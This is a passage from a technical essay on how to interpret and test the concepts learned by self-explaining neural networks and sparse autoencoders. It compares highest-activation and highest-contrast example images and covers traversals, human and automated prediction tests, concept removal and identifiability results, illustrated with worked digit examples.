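| Slanted 1 | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

For concept 1, activation selects the 7 with two bars, contrast selects the slanted 1, and relevance to "7" selects the 7 with a short top bar. The 7 with two bars has the strongest diagonal stroke, but the model gives the stroke little weight in that image, perhaps because the two bars already identify the digit. Relevance to "1" selects the slanted 1, so one concept can have a different set of example images for each class.

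In a SENN, a concept's contributions to a class rank images differently from its activations because its relevance scores for that class vary between images or are negative. If the score were the same positive number on every image, the two rankings would be identical.

The developers of relevance maximisation found it more informative than activation when they examined several image-classifier filters that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images with the highest activation suggested that these filters detected white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed that the model used them mainly for written characters, and that several classes in the training data had similar watermarks. One of the filters also helped the model recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads.

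"White strokes" may still be the better name for what activates that filter. "Written characters" describes one use of the filter, and a reader who saw only the most relevant images for the puma class might call it "whiskers". Relevance maximisation is the right choice for explaining a prediction, but it can make a general concept look like a part of one class. In the developers' user study, people detected a model's reliance on a black border more accurately with their method than with ordinary heat maps. The study did not compare relevant images with highest-activation images, so it can't show which are better for naming a concept.

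### Networks with thousands of features

With thousands of features, subtracting all the other activations tends to favour blank images. Near-miss tests avoid this by comparing a feature only with the few features most similar to it. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, a computer can find these neighbours by comparing the feature's decoder direction with all the others, and only the neighbours matter for choosing the test passages. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features with their method would cost about $200, so finding good examples may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the descriptions.

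FALCON uses all the other features, but only to measure how similar two images are, which takes one quick calculation per image. The similarity threshold may not suit sparse autoencoders, because two images that each have 50 equally active features must share 35 of them to reach 0.7. Gu and colleagues avoided this by matching their test images in the vision model's original representation, where most numbers are not zero.

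Kalibhat and colleagues also looked for groups of features that are easier to interpret together. They found that fewer than 20% of the features in the models they studied had enough strongly activating images to be interpreted alone. One feature responded to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another to rockets and morel mushrooms. The images that activated both showed the texture of morels. The contrast score would penalise those images because two features are active on them.

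A network with 2,048 features has about 2.1 million pairs of features and far more groups of three or more, so checking every combination is impractical. The researchers instead recorded which features were strongly active on each image, so the number of groups to check can't exceed the number of images. They kept a group if it occurred on more than ten images and those images were similar according to CLIP.

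The amount of work class contrasting takes depends mostly on the number of classes, because the method always reduces the activations to six patterns, however many units the layer has. With 1,000 classes there are almost a million ordered pairs, but a researcher comparing malamutes and huskies needs only one classifier.

Contrastive training like C-SENN's is harder to scale because its second term compares every concept with every other. The comparison takes a table of 441 numbers for 21 concepts, but would take about 17 billion for 131,000 features, and training would have to update the table repeatedly.

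Relevance maximisation needs one backward pass per image and class, which gives the relevance of every unit in a layer. A researcher who wants to explain a prediction can rank the units by relevance and look up example images for the first few. The researcher doesn't have to label the thousands of other units unless they matter to another prediction.

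## Testing a reading of a concept

Relevance maximisation and the two ranking rules all supply images, which a person interprets by naming or describing the concept. This reading is a hypothesis about what makes the activation rise and fall, and a coherent set of images is not enough to confirm it. Researchers can test it by changing the activation and redrawing the image, by comparing the concept with ones that people have labelled, or by predicting the activation on new images. They can also remove the concept from the model to see how much it matters. Researchers can run all of these tests without assuming that either set of example images is the right one.

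### Latent traversal

The student team behind *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, who thought it arbitrary to show only the top images, built DiSENN, the variant of the SENN with a β-VAE in place of the autoencoder. Its encoder gives each concept a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i instead of a single number. The mean serves as the activation. Besides the reconstruction error, training minimises a penalty, which in its usual form is

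β · ½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − ln σ_i² − 1)

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and a larger β penalizes departures from those values more heavily. The penalty keeps the codes of different images close together, so a code between two of them usually decodes to a plausible picture.

A traversal takes three steps:

1. Encode an image and record the mean for every concept.
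2. Replace one mean, μ_i, with evenly spaced values from μ_i − q to μ_i + q, and leave the others alone. The students set q to a quantile of the concept's activations, so that the range suits the concept.
3. Decode each version and show the pictures in a row.

In one example, the first row showed a digit becoming wider or narrower, and the second showed its slant changing. Each row covers both directions of a concept's scale, so reversing the concept's sign would only reverse the order of the pictures.

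Some rows are harder to name. In the students' explanation of a 7, one row begins with a round blob, which opens at the left to form a 7 and then turns into a diagonal stroke. The students connected this row with the long diagonal of a 7, which meets the horizontal stroke only at the top right. The concept raised the score for "7" and lowered the score for "5", which fits their reading. Concepts 1 and 2 in this explanation still overlapped. The penalty sums a separate term for each concept and never compares two concepts directly, so it encourages independence but doesn't guarantee it.

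An ordinary SENN has a decoder too, but its codes may have gaps between them. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* checks this by encoding ten random test digits, adding random noise to the codes and decoding the result. The pictures from DiSENN, the paper's β-VAE variant, looked visibly better than those from the ordinary SENN. A clear traversal may therefore require a different model, and a reading of a DiSENN's concept does not carry over to a concept in the ordinary SENN.

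The same project made traversals for "style" numbers, which a separate autoencoder learns so that the concepts don't have to store details irrelevant to the label. The researchers had the decoder draw a 4, set all but one style number to zero, and varied that one from −2 to 2. In one row of images, the horizontal line of the 4 moved from high to low. In two other rows the digit seemed to rotate, so two style numbers may have meant much the same thing.

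A traversal shows what the decoder produces for a given activation, whereas a reading is about what the encoder responds to. A researcher could connect the two by feeding the decoded pictures back into the encoder. For example, if the researcher sets a concept to 2 and the encoder returns 1.9 for the resulting picture, the picture contains something that activates the concept. If the encoder returns 0.3, the picture is a poor guide to what activates it. The other activations should stay roughly the same. If they move, the traversal shows several concepts changing at once.

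### Traversal with an image generator

Small decoders produce blurred pictures of anything more complicated than a digit. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a generator that can already draw realistic images. The paper's model, VisCoIN, computes concept activations from the hidden layers of a trained classifier. A small network called the concept translator converts these activations into the generator's latent code, and the generator draws the image. To visualise a concept, the researchers multiply its activation by a factor λ, keep the others fixed, and compare the result with the picture for λ = 1. They found factors up to 3 or 4 to be reliable.

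For a concept that mattered to the class "bronzed cowbird", multiplying the activation by 4 enlarged the bird's red eye, so the researchers named the concept "red eye". For a concept in photographs of faces, the same procedure increased both squinting and beards. Highest-activation photographs of bearded, squinting men would not have shown whether the concept depended on one feature or both. In the generated images the two features change together, but either the concept or the generator could be responsible.

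Parekh and colleagues also measured whether a concept changes different images in the same way. For each concept, they generated two versions of many images, one with the activation at twice its highest observed value and one with it at zero. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart and tested it on new images. The table gives the average accuracy over all concepts for VisCoIN and two earlier models that learn concepts without labels. Guessing would give 50%.

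| Images | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 85.5% | 82.6% | 57.0% |
| Birds | 85.0% | 72.6% | 55.6% |
| Cars | 82.7% | 70.0% | 54.9% |

The score on this test measures how consistent a concept's effect is, not whether the concept has one meaning. A concept that always adds a squint and a beard would score as well as one that adds only a squint.

A further test, on birds, comes closer to checking the names given to concepts. The dataset has labels for 312 attributes, and the researchers trained a network to recognise them in generated images. For each concept, they found the attribute whose probability most often rose by more than 0.2 when the concept went from zero to a high value. On average, that attribute's probability rose by this much in 41.7% of the images for VisCoIN and 18.8% for FLINT. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the best match among 312 attributes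 can be partly due to chance.

Parekh and colleagues left the original SENN out of their comparisons because its stability penalty takes too much computation on large images. Their examples start from the images that activate a concept most within a class, so they still depend partly on the highest-activation rule. An independent test would start from ordinary images. Even then, a concept will be hard to visualise if the generator can't produce the feature it represents.

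### Comparison with labelled concepts

If people have labelled some features, a researcher can check whether a learned concept matches one of them. For example, an appendix to *Concept Activation Regions* describes a test with four labelled features: vertical lines, horizontal lines, loops and curvature. The test matched three of a SENN's five concepts with the first three features.

For each feature, the researchers collected positive examples, which had it, and an equal number of negative examples, which did not. They then measured how close an image x was to each group inside the network:

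ρ(x) = (average similarity to the positive examples) − (average similarity to the negative examples)

The concept density score ρ(x) is positive when the image is closer to the positive examples. The researchers correlated it with the SENN's relevance score θ_i(x) across the test images.

| SENN concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
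| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | −0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

The negative correlations complicate the matches for concepts 2, 3 and 5. Concept 2 correlates with curvature at −0.69, almost as strongly as it does with vertical lines, because the researchers assigned the labels by digit. They counted every 1, 4 and 7 as having a vertical line and every other digit as having curvature, so the two labels are exact opposites. The test can't show whether concept 2 means "vertical line", "no curves" or "a 1, a 4 or a 7". The labels also don't account for differences in handwriting, so every 2 counts as having a loop, whether or not the writer drew one.

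Concept 5 correlates most strongly with horizontal lines, and that correlation is negative. If training had happened to give the concept the opposite sign, its relevance scores would also have reversed, and it would have correlated with "horizontal line" at 0.63 and "loop" at −0.57.

Because the labels depend only on the digit, the comparison effectively has ten data points rather than thousands. If a concept's relevance also depended only on the digit, with a random value for each, its correlation with a given label would reach 0.71 in either direction roughly 2% of the time and 0.57 roughly 9% of the time. Two of the four labels are opposites, so the table contains about fifteen separate comparisons. Chance would not usually produce two correlations of 0.71 among these, but a correlation of 0.57 would not be surprising.

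The comparison also uses relevance scores, which measure how much weight the model gives a concept, while example images are chosen by activation. The SENN might give a stroke concept a large weight on images where the stroke is faint. To test a reading based on example images, a researcher should correlate the labels with h_i(x) instead, preferably using labels for individual images. Either comparison can confirm only readings that are on the list of labels.

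### Asking people to predict activations

A correct reading of a concept should help someone predict which new images activate it. Testing those predictions requires no list of labels, and it can be used to compare different kinds of examples.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could use reference images to predict what activates a channel of an image classifier. On each trial, a participant saw some reference images that activated the channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Some trials used photographs as references, and others used synthetic images made by maximising the channel's activation.

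| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% |
| Synthetic images | 82% |
| None | Close to 50% |

These results come from ten participants, who were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly, and more confident. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. It made little difference whether the researchers chose channels at random or picked ones that looked interpretable.

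With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. Showing nine images instead of one tended to raise accuracy, as did adding images with minimal activation.

The photographs are highest-activation images, so the experiment shows that such images can be informative. It also suggests that sorting a dataset works better than generating images, at least when the goal is high activation. Borowski and colleagues did not generate images by subtracting the activations of other channels, so their result doesn't show how well synthetic high-contrast images would do.

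The task was designed to measure the best people could do, so the questions were easy. A participant who sees nine dogs and must choose between a dog and a bridge will be right whether the channel responds to dogs, fur or animals. People can also succeed by matching colours and textures, without being able to say what the channel responds to. High accuracy when participants see images is therefore weaker evidence for a particular name than high accuracy when they are given only the name.

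### Automated scoring

People can test only a few concepts at a time, so recent studies have models answer the questions. In their work with low-activation and edited images, for example, Gu and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6-Terra as the judge. Given only highest-activation images, it chose correctly 61.0% to 74.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and the vision model.

This is far below the 92% that people achieved with photographs, but the questions were harder. Borowski and colleagues took their two photographs from opposite ends of the activation range, whereas Gu and colleagues used pairs of similar images. The gap therefore can't show whether people or models are better judges.

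Gu and colleagues also filtered the features before sampling from them at random. They excluded any feature that was active on more than 0.1% of the images, any that never activated, and any with more than 20% of its activation on the background. Their scores therefore describe rare features of foreground objects. The first condition would exclude almost every concept in a SENN, because a SENN describes every image with the same handful of concepts.

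Other studies give the judge a written description instead of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies this to features of a language model, with several precautions:

- The passages for writing a description and those for testing it come from separate articles, about 500,000 tokens of each.
- The writer sees up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's activation range.
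- Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write descriptions and test the other's.

For each test passage, the judge answers whether the feature is active, and the researchers record how strongly it favours "yes" over "no". They summarise these scores with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The measure doesn't depend on the judge's threshold for answering "yes", which matters if one model says "yes" more readily than another.

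Having two models test each other's explanations guards against explanations that only the model that wrote them can interpret. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lacks this safeguard in its printed examples, where the same model, Gemma4-12b, writes the explanation and predicts activations from it. Gemma4-12b explains features of a vision model using captions of image patches, not the patches themselves. Each caption comes with an activation from 0 to 10. For one feature, the captions include a blue and white sky (6), a green leaf (6), a grassy field (5), a bird's wing (3) and a bird's feathers (3).

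A model might reasonably label the feature as responding to natural backgrounds even if it responds to smooth changes of colour or to slightly out-of-focus patches, because the captions don't mention these properties. A low score could therefore mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that the captions leave out the property it responds to.

Judges that look at images avoid this problem but may focus on the wrong part of the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* tries two remedies when generating descriptions from top images. One hides every patch where the feature is inactive, and the other overlays a heat map of the activation. Neither can be applied directly to the SENN on MNIST, whose encoder gives one number for the whole image rather than one per patch. Heat maps also don't help when two features respond to the same pixels, such as the colour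 and texture of a wing.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that the automated score for a single feature can change considerably depending on which examples are drawn. Automated scoring is easy to repeat, so a researcher should run the test with several draws. They should also ask people to answer some of the same questions, to check that the model's answers resemble theirs.

### Removing a concept

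Prediction tests measure whether a person or model can tell when a concept is active, but not whether the concept affects the network's decisions. To test that, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove the concept and check whether the network's prediction changes.

Because a SENN sums its terms, a researcher can remove a concept by setting θ_i(x) to zero, which deletes the product θ_i(x) h_i(x) and leaves every other term unchanged. In an ordinary image classifier, a researcher has to remove a feature by covering pixels with black or an average colour, which creates an image unlike those in the training data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell after each removal, and correlated these falls with the relevance scores. If the scores reflect true importance, the correlation should be high.

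The invented digit from the first worked example, which the model labels "2", shows why this comparison needs care. Its scores were 0.5 for "7" and 1.0 for "2", so the softmax gives "2" a probability of 62%. The next table shows the effect of removing one concept at a time from both scores.

| Concept removed | Relevance to "2" | Contribution to "2" | New probability of "2" | Fall in percentage points |
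|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 99% | −37 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38% | 24 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 5% | 58 |

Concept 3 has the lowest relevance to "2", but removing it causes the largest fall, because its relevance and activation are both negative and so its contribution is positive. Across the three concepts, the fall correlates at −0.24 with the relevance score and at almost 1 with the contribution. A SENN with signed activations could therefore do badly on the original test even if its explanation is exactly right. Comparing the falls with contributions avoids this problem.

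Removing a concept from a SENN may not show how important the underlying image feature is to the model. The parametrizer takes the whole image as input, so the relevance scores of other concepts may depend on the same diagonal stroke that activates concept 1. Removing concept 1 doesn't remove that dependence, so the stroke may still be important even if the prediction barely changes. The same applies if concept 1 has a duplicate and only one of the two is removed.

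Removing a concept shows whether it is worth naming carefully, but not which of two names is correct, because the result doesn't depend on the name. If removing concept 3 lowers the probability of "2" by 58 points, it does so whether the concept means "curve", "flat base" or nothing that people would recognise.

Parekh and colleagues removed concepts in a way that also changes the image. They set to zero every concept whose contribution to the predicted class, relative to the largest absolute contribution, exceeded a threshold. They then used the generator to produce a new image and measured how much the probability of the original class fell. The table gives the median fall over 1,000 test images with a threshold of 0.1.

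| Images | VisCoIN | FLINT | Same number of random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.267 | 0.254 | 0.030 |
| Birds | 0.251 | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| Cars | 0.161 | 0.001 | 0.035 |

On birds and cars, removing FLINT's important concepts had almost no effect on the redrawn image. This may be due as much to how the image is generated as to the concepts themselves. VisCoIN's training includes a term that rewards the generator for images that the classifier labels the same way as the originals. Removing that term reduced the median fall for birds, at a threshold of 0.2, from 0.146 to 0.001. A concept can matter to the prediction without affecting the redrawn image if the model hasn't been trained to show it.

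### A prediction test for both sets of images

The prediction test could also compare highest-activation images with highest-contrast images, and the procedure below is a proposal for doing so. Gu and colleagues used a similar design, but the images they added to the top examples had low activation of the same feature, not high contrast.

1. Divide the dataset in two. Use one part to choose example images and the other for questions.
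2. For one concept, choose nine images by activation and nine by contrast, after correcting the contrast score for sign and scale.
3. From the second part, choose pairs of images with clearly different activations of the concept.
4. Show each participant one set of nine and ask which image in each pair activates the concept more. A third group sees nine random images, as a baseline.
5. Repeat this for every concept in the SENN, with new participants or with a different set for each concept, so that nobody sees both sets for one concept.

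The outcome can depend on the choice of pairs. In an invented example, the concept responds mainly to diagonal strokes and somewhat to top bars. A reader who sees the highest-activation set says the concept means "7", while a reader who sees the highest-contrast set says it means "slanted line".

| Pair | Activations | Reader who says "7" | Reader who says "slanted line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted 7 and round 0 | 8 and 0 | Picks the 7, correctly | Picks the 7, correctly |
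| Slanted 1 and 7 with an upright stem | 5 and 3 | Picks the 7, wrongly | Picks the 1, correctly |
| Slanted 7 and slanted 1 | 8 and 5 | Picks the 7, correctly | Has to guess |

If all the pairs resembled the first, both groups would score near 100% and the test would show no difference between them. Pairs like the second favour the contrast set, and pairs like the third favour the activation set. A researcher should therefore include all three kinds and report the results for each separately. The pairs can be sorted by whether the image with the higher activation also has the higher contrast. It does in the first two pairs, if the round 0 mostly activates other concepts. In the third, the 7's top bar may give the 1 the higher contrast.

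The test also needs enough answers. With 1,000 independent answers per group and an accuracy near 75%, the difference between two groups has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points from chance, so a ten-point difference would be clear but a two-point difference would not. Answers from the same person or about the same pair are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A model can easily supply more answers, but adding pairs and concepts helps more than asking about the same pairs again.

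Participants could still do well by matching shapes without forming any reading of the concept. The researcher can ask each participant to write down a name for the concept, then test the names by having new people answer the same questions using only those names. If accuracy stays about the same, the names capture most of what the images conveyed. If it drops to near 50%, the images helped participants in a way that the names do not express.

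## What the concept means when the two rules disagree

A name scores well on the prediction test if it helps people predict activations. Whether a name should do that depends on what counts as a concept's meaning, which could be at least four things: what activates the concept most, what it detects that the other concepts do not, its whole pattern of response, or its effect on the model's prediction.

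The two rules can lead to different names for one concept. In the invented SENN with five digits, concept 1 responds to diagonal strokes and concept 2 to top bars. The two highest-activation images of concept 1 are 7s, but its two highest-contrast images are slanted 1s.

### What activates the concept most

The case for the highest-activation images starts from the model:

1. An explanation of a prediction should describe the quantities that the model used to make it.
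2. A SENN's prediction uses h_i(x), multiplied by θ_i(x). The model never computes the contrast score.
3. The images with the highest activation are the clearest examples of what makes h_i(x) large.
4. Therefore, the concept means whatever those images have in common.

The second premise follows directly from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's prediction formula. It counts against the contrast rule because h₁ − h₂ − h₃ is not part of the computation.

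The third premise is weaker than the first two. The model also uses moderate activations, so those two support describing all of a concept's activations, not just the highest. The top images may also share something that has no effect on the activation, such as the top bar on both 7s.

Any short display leaves most images out. If strokes alone drive the activation, ranking by activation will put the images with the strongest strokes first, but this defense of the ranking fails when other features also drive the activation.

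### What the concept detects that the others do not

The case for the highest-contrast images starts from the reader:

1. A SENN's explanation lists several concepts side by side, each with its contribution.
2. Readers need names that tell these concepts apart.
3. A name that fits several of the concepts does not tell them apart.
4. The highest-contrast images show what activates one concept while the others stay quiet.
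5. Therefore, the name should come from those images.

The digits illustrate the third premise. The two 7s with the highest activation of concept 1 also have the highest activation of concept 2, at 6 and 5. If the highest-activation rule picks two images per concept, both concepts get the same prototypes, and a reader would probably name both of them "7". The explanation would then say that "7" raises the score by 3 and "7" lowers it by 1, which is useless. The contrast rule gives concept 1 the slanted 1s instead.

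The highest-contrast rule works less well for concept 2, whose contrast is negative on all five digits. The highest contrasts are −3.5, for the 1 with a tiny flag, and −4, for a 7. Both images contain a diagonal stroke, so a reader could easily give concept 2 the name that suits concept 1. The fourth premise fails here because the dataset has no image of a bar without a diagonal stroke.

A more general objection is that the concept's name depends on what else the network has learned. For example, if the network gained a horse concept, horses would drop out of the contrast set for "animal".

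One reply is that labels often depend on their surroundings. "The tall one" identifies a person in one group but not in another. Similarly, "slanted line" can be a good label within one SENN's list of concepts. But this reply implies that the contrast images don't describe the concept on its own. The argument from the reader supports using the contrast images to choose between names that already fit the activations, but not to replace checking the activations.

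### The whole pattern of response

The model uses a concept's activation at every level, and two concepts can have the same top images but respond differently to the rest. A concept's meaning is therefore its full pattern of activations, which a name can only summarise.

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a bird classifier in which the images that score highest on one concept show white birds and those that score lowest show mostly black ones. "White bird" describes only the high end of this concept, while "how white the plumage is" describes the whole scale.

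A reader can use a list of thousands of activations to judge a short name for a concept, although the list is too long for anyone to grasp and so arguably can't be what the reader means by the concept. The next table shows such a judgment for concept 1, with a round 0 added to the five digits.

| Image | Activation | Fits "7" | Fits "1" | Fits "diagonal stroke" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with a top bar and a crossbar | 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
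| 7 with a top bar | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 with a straight neck | 7 | No | No | Yes |
| Slanted 1 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slanted 1 with a tiny flag | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Round 0 | 0 | No | No | No |

Suppose a reader sorts the images by whether they fit a name, then predicts each image's activation as the average of its group. "Diagonal stroke" then accounts for 68% of the variation in activation, "7" for 50% and "1" for 6%. The longer description "diagonal stroke, strongest in 7s" divides the images into three groups and accounts for 90%. These shares depend on the dataset; adding a second round 0, for example, would raise the share for "diagonal stroke" to 78%.

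The highest-activation images suggest the name "7", which doesn't account for the concept's strong responses to the 2 and the 1s. The highest-contrast images, two slanted 1s, suggest either "1", which is nearly worthless, or "slanted line", which is about as good as "diagonal stroke". Those two images alone don't show which name is better, but comparing them with the 7s does, because the two sets have a diagonal stroke in common.

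The 7s may have higher activations because their strokes are longer, or because concept 1 also responds to the bar. A researcher could test this by drawing a top bar on the slanted 1, whose activation is 5, and running it through the encoder again. If the activation stays near 5, the bar doesn't affect it, and longer strokes are the more likely explanation. If it rises to 8, the concept responds to the bar too, and the contrast images didn't show part of its meaning. Erasing the bar from a 7 would be a second check.

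### The effect on the prediction

A SENN's explanation is supposed to account for a prediction, and a concept affects the prediction only through θ_i(x)h_i(x). One could conclude that a concept's meaning is its effect on the class scores.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about language models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They describe a feature active mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote more about war. Neither observation is enough to interpret the feature, but together they suggest it represents expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

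The researchers tested descriptions of thousands of features in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random features, one at a time, and collected the text the model wrote each time. A judge then had to pick the text that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

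Descriptions based on top examples generally did better on the input test, while those based on the feature's effects did better on the output test. For one group of features from the language model Gemma-2, descriptions based on top examples led to a correct choice on the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for two methods based on effects. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave better results on both tests than any one kind alone, except that a more elaborate method based on top examples remained slightly ahead on the input test. *ADAG* (2026) also treats the two questions separately, using one prompt to describe what activates a neuron and another to describe which continuations it promotes or suppresses.

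Equating a concept's meaning with its effect is a problem in a SENN because a single concept would then have many meanings. The relevance score varies with the image and the class, so a concept could raise the score for "7" in one digit image and lower it in another.

The effect-based view is right that a reader who knows only a concept's name can't tell whether it counted for or against the prediction. The best reply is to report the effect separately from the name. For example, an explanation could include both the presence of a diagonal stroke and the 3 points it added to the score for "7". The name comes from the activations, and the 3 points come from the contribution.

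### Extraction weights and signal patterns

Neuroscientists distinguish between the weights that extract a signal from recordings and the pattern that the signal produces in them. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference with two recording channels. The first contains a brain signal s and a heartbeat d. The second contains only the heartbeat:

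x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal s, so the extraction weights are (1, −1). The signal appears only in the first channel, so its pattern is (1, 0). The second channel gets a large weight only because it cancels the heartbeat. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where the signal comes from could cut in the wrong place.

In another example, two experimental conditions have different averages in channel 1 and the same average in channel 2. The best linear classifier still gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

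Haufe and colleagues show how to turn weights into a pattern. For a single extracted signal ŝ with weights w, the pattern is proportional to

Σ_x w = Cov[x, ŝ]

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry measures how one channel varies with the extracted signal. In the classifier example, the entry for channel 2 is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, which correctly shows that the channel carries no information about the condition. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses the same transformation to interpret classifiers of brain connectivity.

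The contrast score resembles an extraction filter. With three concepts, it applies the weights (1, −1, −1) to the activations. If h₁ = s + d, h₂ = d and the third concept is inactive, the score equals s, the same result as subtracting the second channel from the first.

We can therefore also apply the transformation to the contrast score. Over the original five digits, the covariances of the score for concept 1 with the three activations are −3.6, −5.2 and −3.9. Although the formula adds the activation of concept 1, the images with high scores have less of concept 1 than average. The covariance with the top bar is the largest in magnitude, so for these digits the score for "diagonal stroke" mostly measures missing bars.

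A researcher can run this check on any SENN using the saved activations. If the concepts are uncorrelated and equally variable, the covariances are proportional to (1, −1, −1), and images with high contrast also tend to have high activation. Haufe and colleagues similarly found that extraction weights can be interpreted directly only when the channels are uncorrelated with one another and so are the extracted signals.

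The parallel is limited in two ways. Haufe and colleagues consider weights fitted to the data, whereas the contrast rule always subtracts the other activations at full strength. If h₂ were 2d, the score would be s − d, which overcorrects for the heartbeat. The highest-activation rule also doesn't give the signal's pattern, because it ranks images by one activation, while the pattern describes how a signal appears in every channel.

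The most important difference is that researchers know a heartbeat is not the brain signal they want, but in a SENN nobody knows in advance whether the part shared by two concepts is a nuisance. If concept 1 responds to strokes and bars together, subtracting the bar removes part of its meaning. The work on brain recordings gives good reason not to treat high contrast as proof of what a concept represents, but it doesn't show that the highest-activation images represent the concept correctly.

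### Whether there is a single right meaning

All four accounts take the learned concept as given, but training might just as well have produced different ones. Researchers call a model identifiable if the data and the training method determine its concepts, usually except for their order, sign and scale.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved an impossibility result for methods that learn only from images. They assume that each image comes from a few hidden factors, such as width and slant, which vary independently. For any such set of two or more factors, another set mixes all of them and produces exactly the same distribution of images. A method that separates the factors in one set must mix those in the other, and the images don't determine which set is real.

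Normally distributed factors give a simple example. If width w and slant s are independent and have the same variance, then

u = (w + s)/√2 and v = (w − s)/√2

are also independent and have the same distribution. A decoder that first converts u and v back into w and s would draw the same images. "Width" and "slant" are easier to name, but nothing in the images makes them more correct than the mixtures.

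The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating images. Locatello and colleagues point out that separating the factors may still be possible in practice, because real images have structure that a suitable method could use. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats this qualification and notes that some models may naturally find the right factors.

In their experiments, though, this didn't happen reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods, including the β-VAE that the student projects later built into their SENNs. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to recognise the good models without labels for the true factors.

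### An equally good SENN with different concepts

A SENN also learns from class labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the printed loss of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allows a similar ambiguity. Let M be any invertible k × k matrix, and replace the activations and relevance scores with

h′(x) = M h(x) and θ′(x) = (M⁻¹)ᵀ θ(x)

The matrices cancel in the prediction, since θ′ᵀh′ = θᵀM⁻¹M h = θᵀh. They also cancel in the stability term, because the new Jacobian is MJ. If the decoder first multiplies its input by M⁻¹, the reconstruction is the same too. The new SENN therefore has the same predictions and loss as the old one, but different concepts. Reversing or rescaling a concept is a special case of this change.

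Unless there are exactly two concepts, M can be chosen to replace every activation with its contrast score, and the original activations can still be recovered. With three concepts, for example, the original activation of concept 1 is h₁ = −(c₂ + c₃)/2. The 7 with activations (9, 6, 5) has contrast scores (−2, −8, −10), and −(−8 − 10)/2 gives back 9. In the new SENN, the highest-activation images of concept 1 are the slanted 1s that had the highest contrast in the old SENN.

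This weakens the argument from the model. A given SENN uses h₁ and not c₁, but another SENN with the same loss uses c₁. The choice between them may depend on the random starting weights or on details of the training procedure.

The trained network computes h₁, so a person explaining its predictions should describe h₁ rather than treat both readings as equally good. The ambiguity matters to a reader who wants to go further and claim that diagonal strokes are among the basic parts of digits.

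A preference for sparse codes, such as a penalty on the number of active concepts, could break the tie. The plain slanted 1 activates one of the original concepts, but its contrast scores are (5, −5, −5), so it activates all three of the new ones. The penalty would therefore favour the original SENN for this image.

### When unsupervised training can recover the factors

Leemann and colleagues give conditions under which a method can recover the true factors from a trained encoder's output. Each factor must always be a linear combination of the encoder's outputs. The table lists the further conditions for four methods.

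| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on the images or the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with different variances | The encoder represents the factors in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis | Independent, and at most one normally distributed | None |
| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Each factor changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | None | The factors' effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative sizes differ between at least two images |

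The last two methods also require what Leemann and colleagues call a faithful encoder, which ignores any change in the image that the factors don't cause. The final condition in the table excludes cases like a sky with one factor for its left half and another for its right half. If both factors always affect the image equally strongly, a method could just as well divide the sky into upper and lower halves.

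In handwritten 7s, the stroke and the top bar occur together, so the first two methods don't apply. They mostly occupy different pixels, so the disjoint method roughly fits. That method doesn't fit slant and thickness, because they change many of the same pixels.

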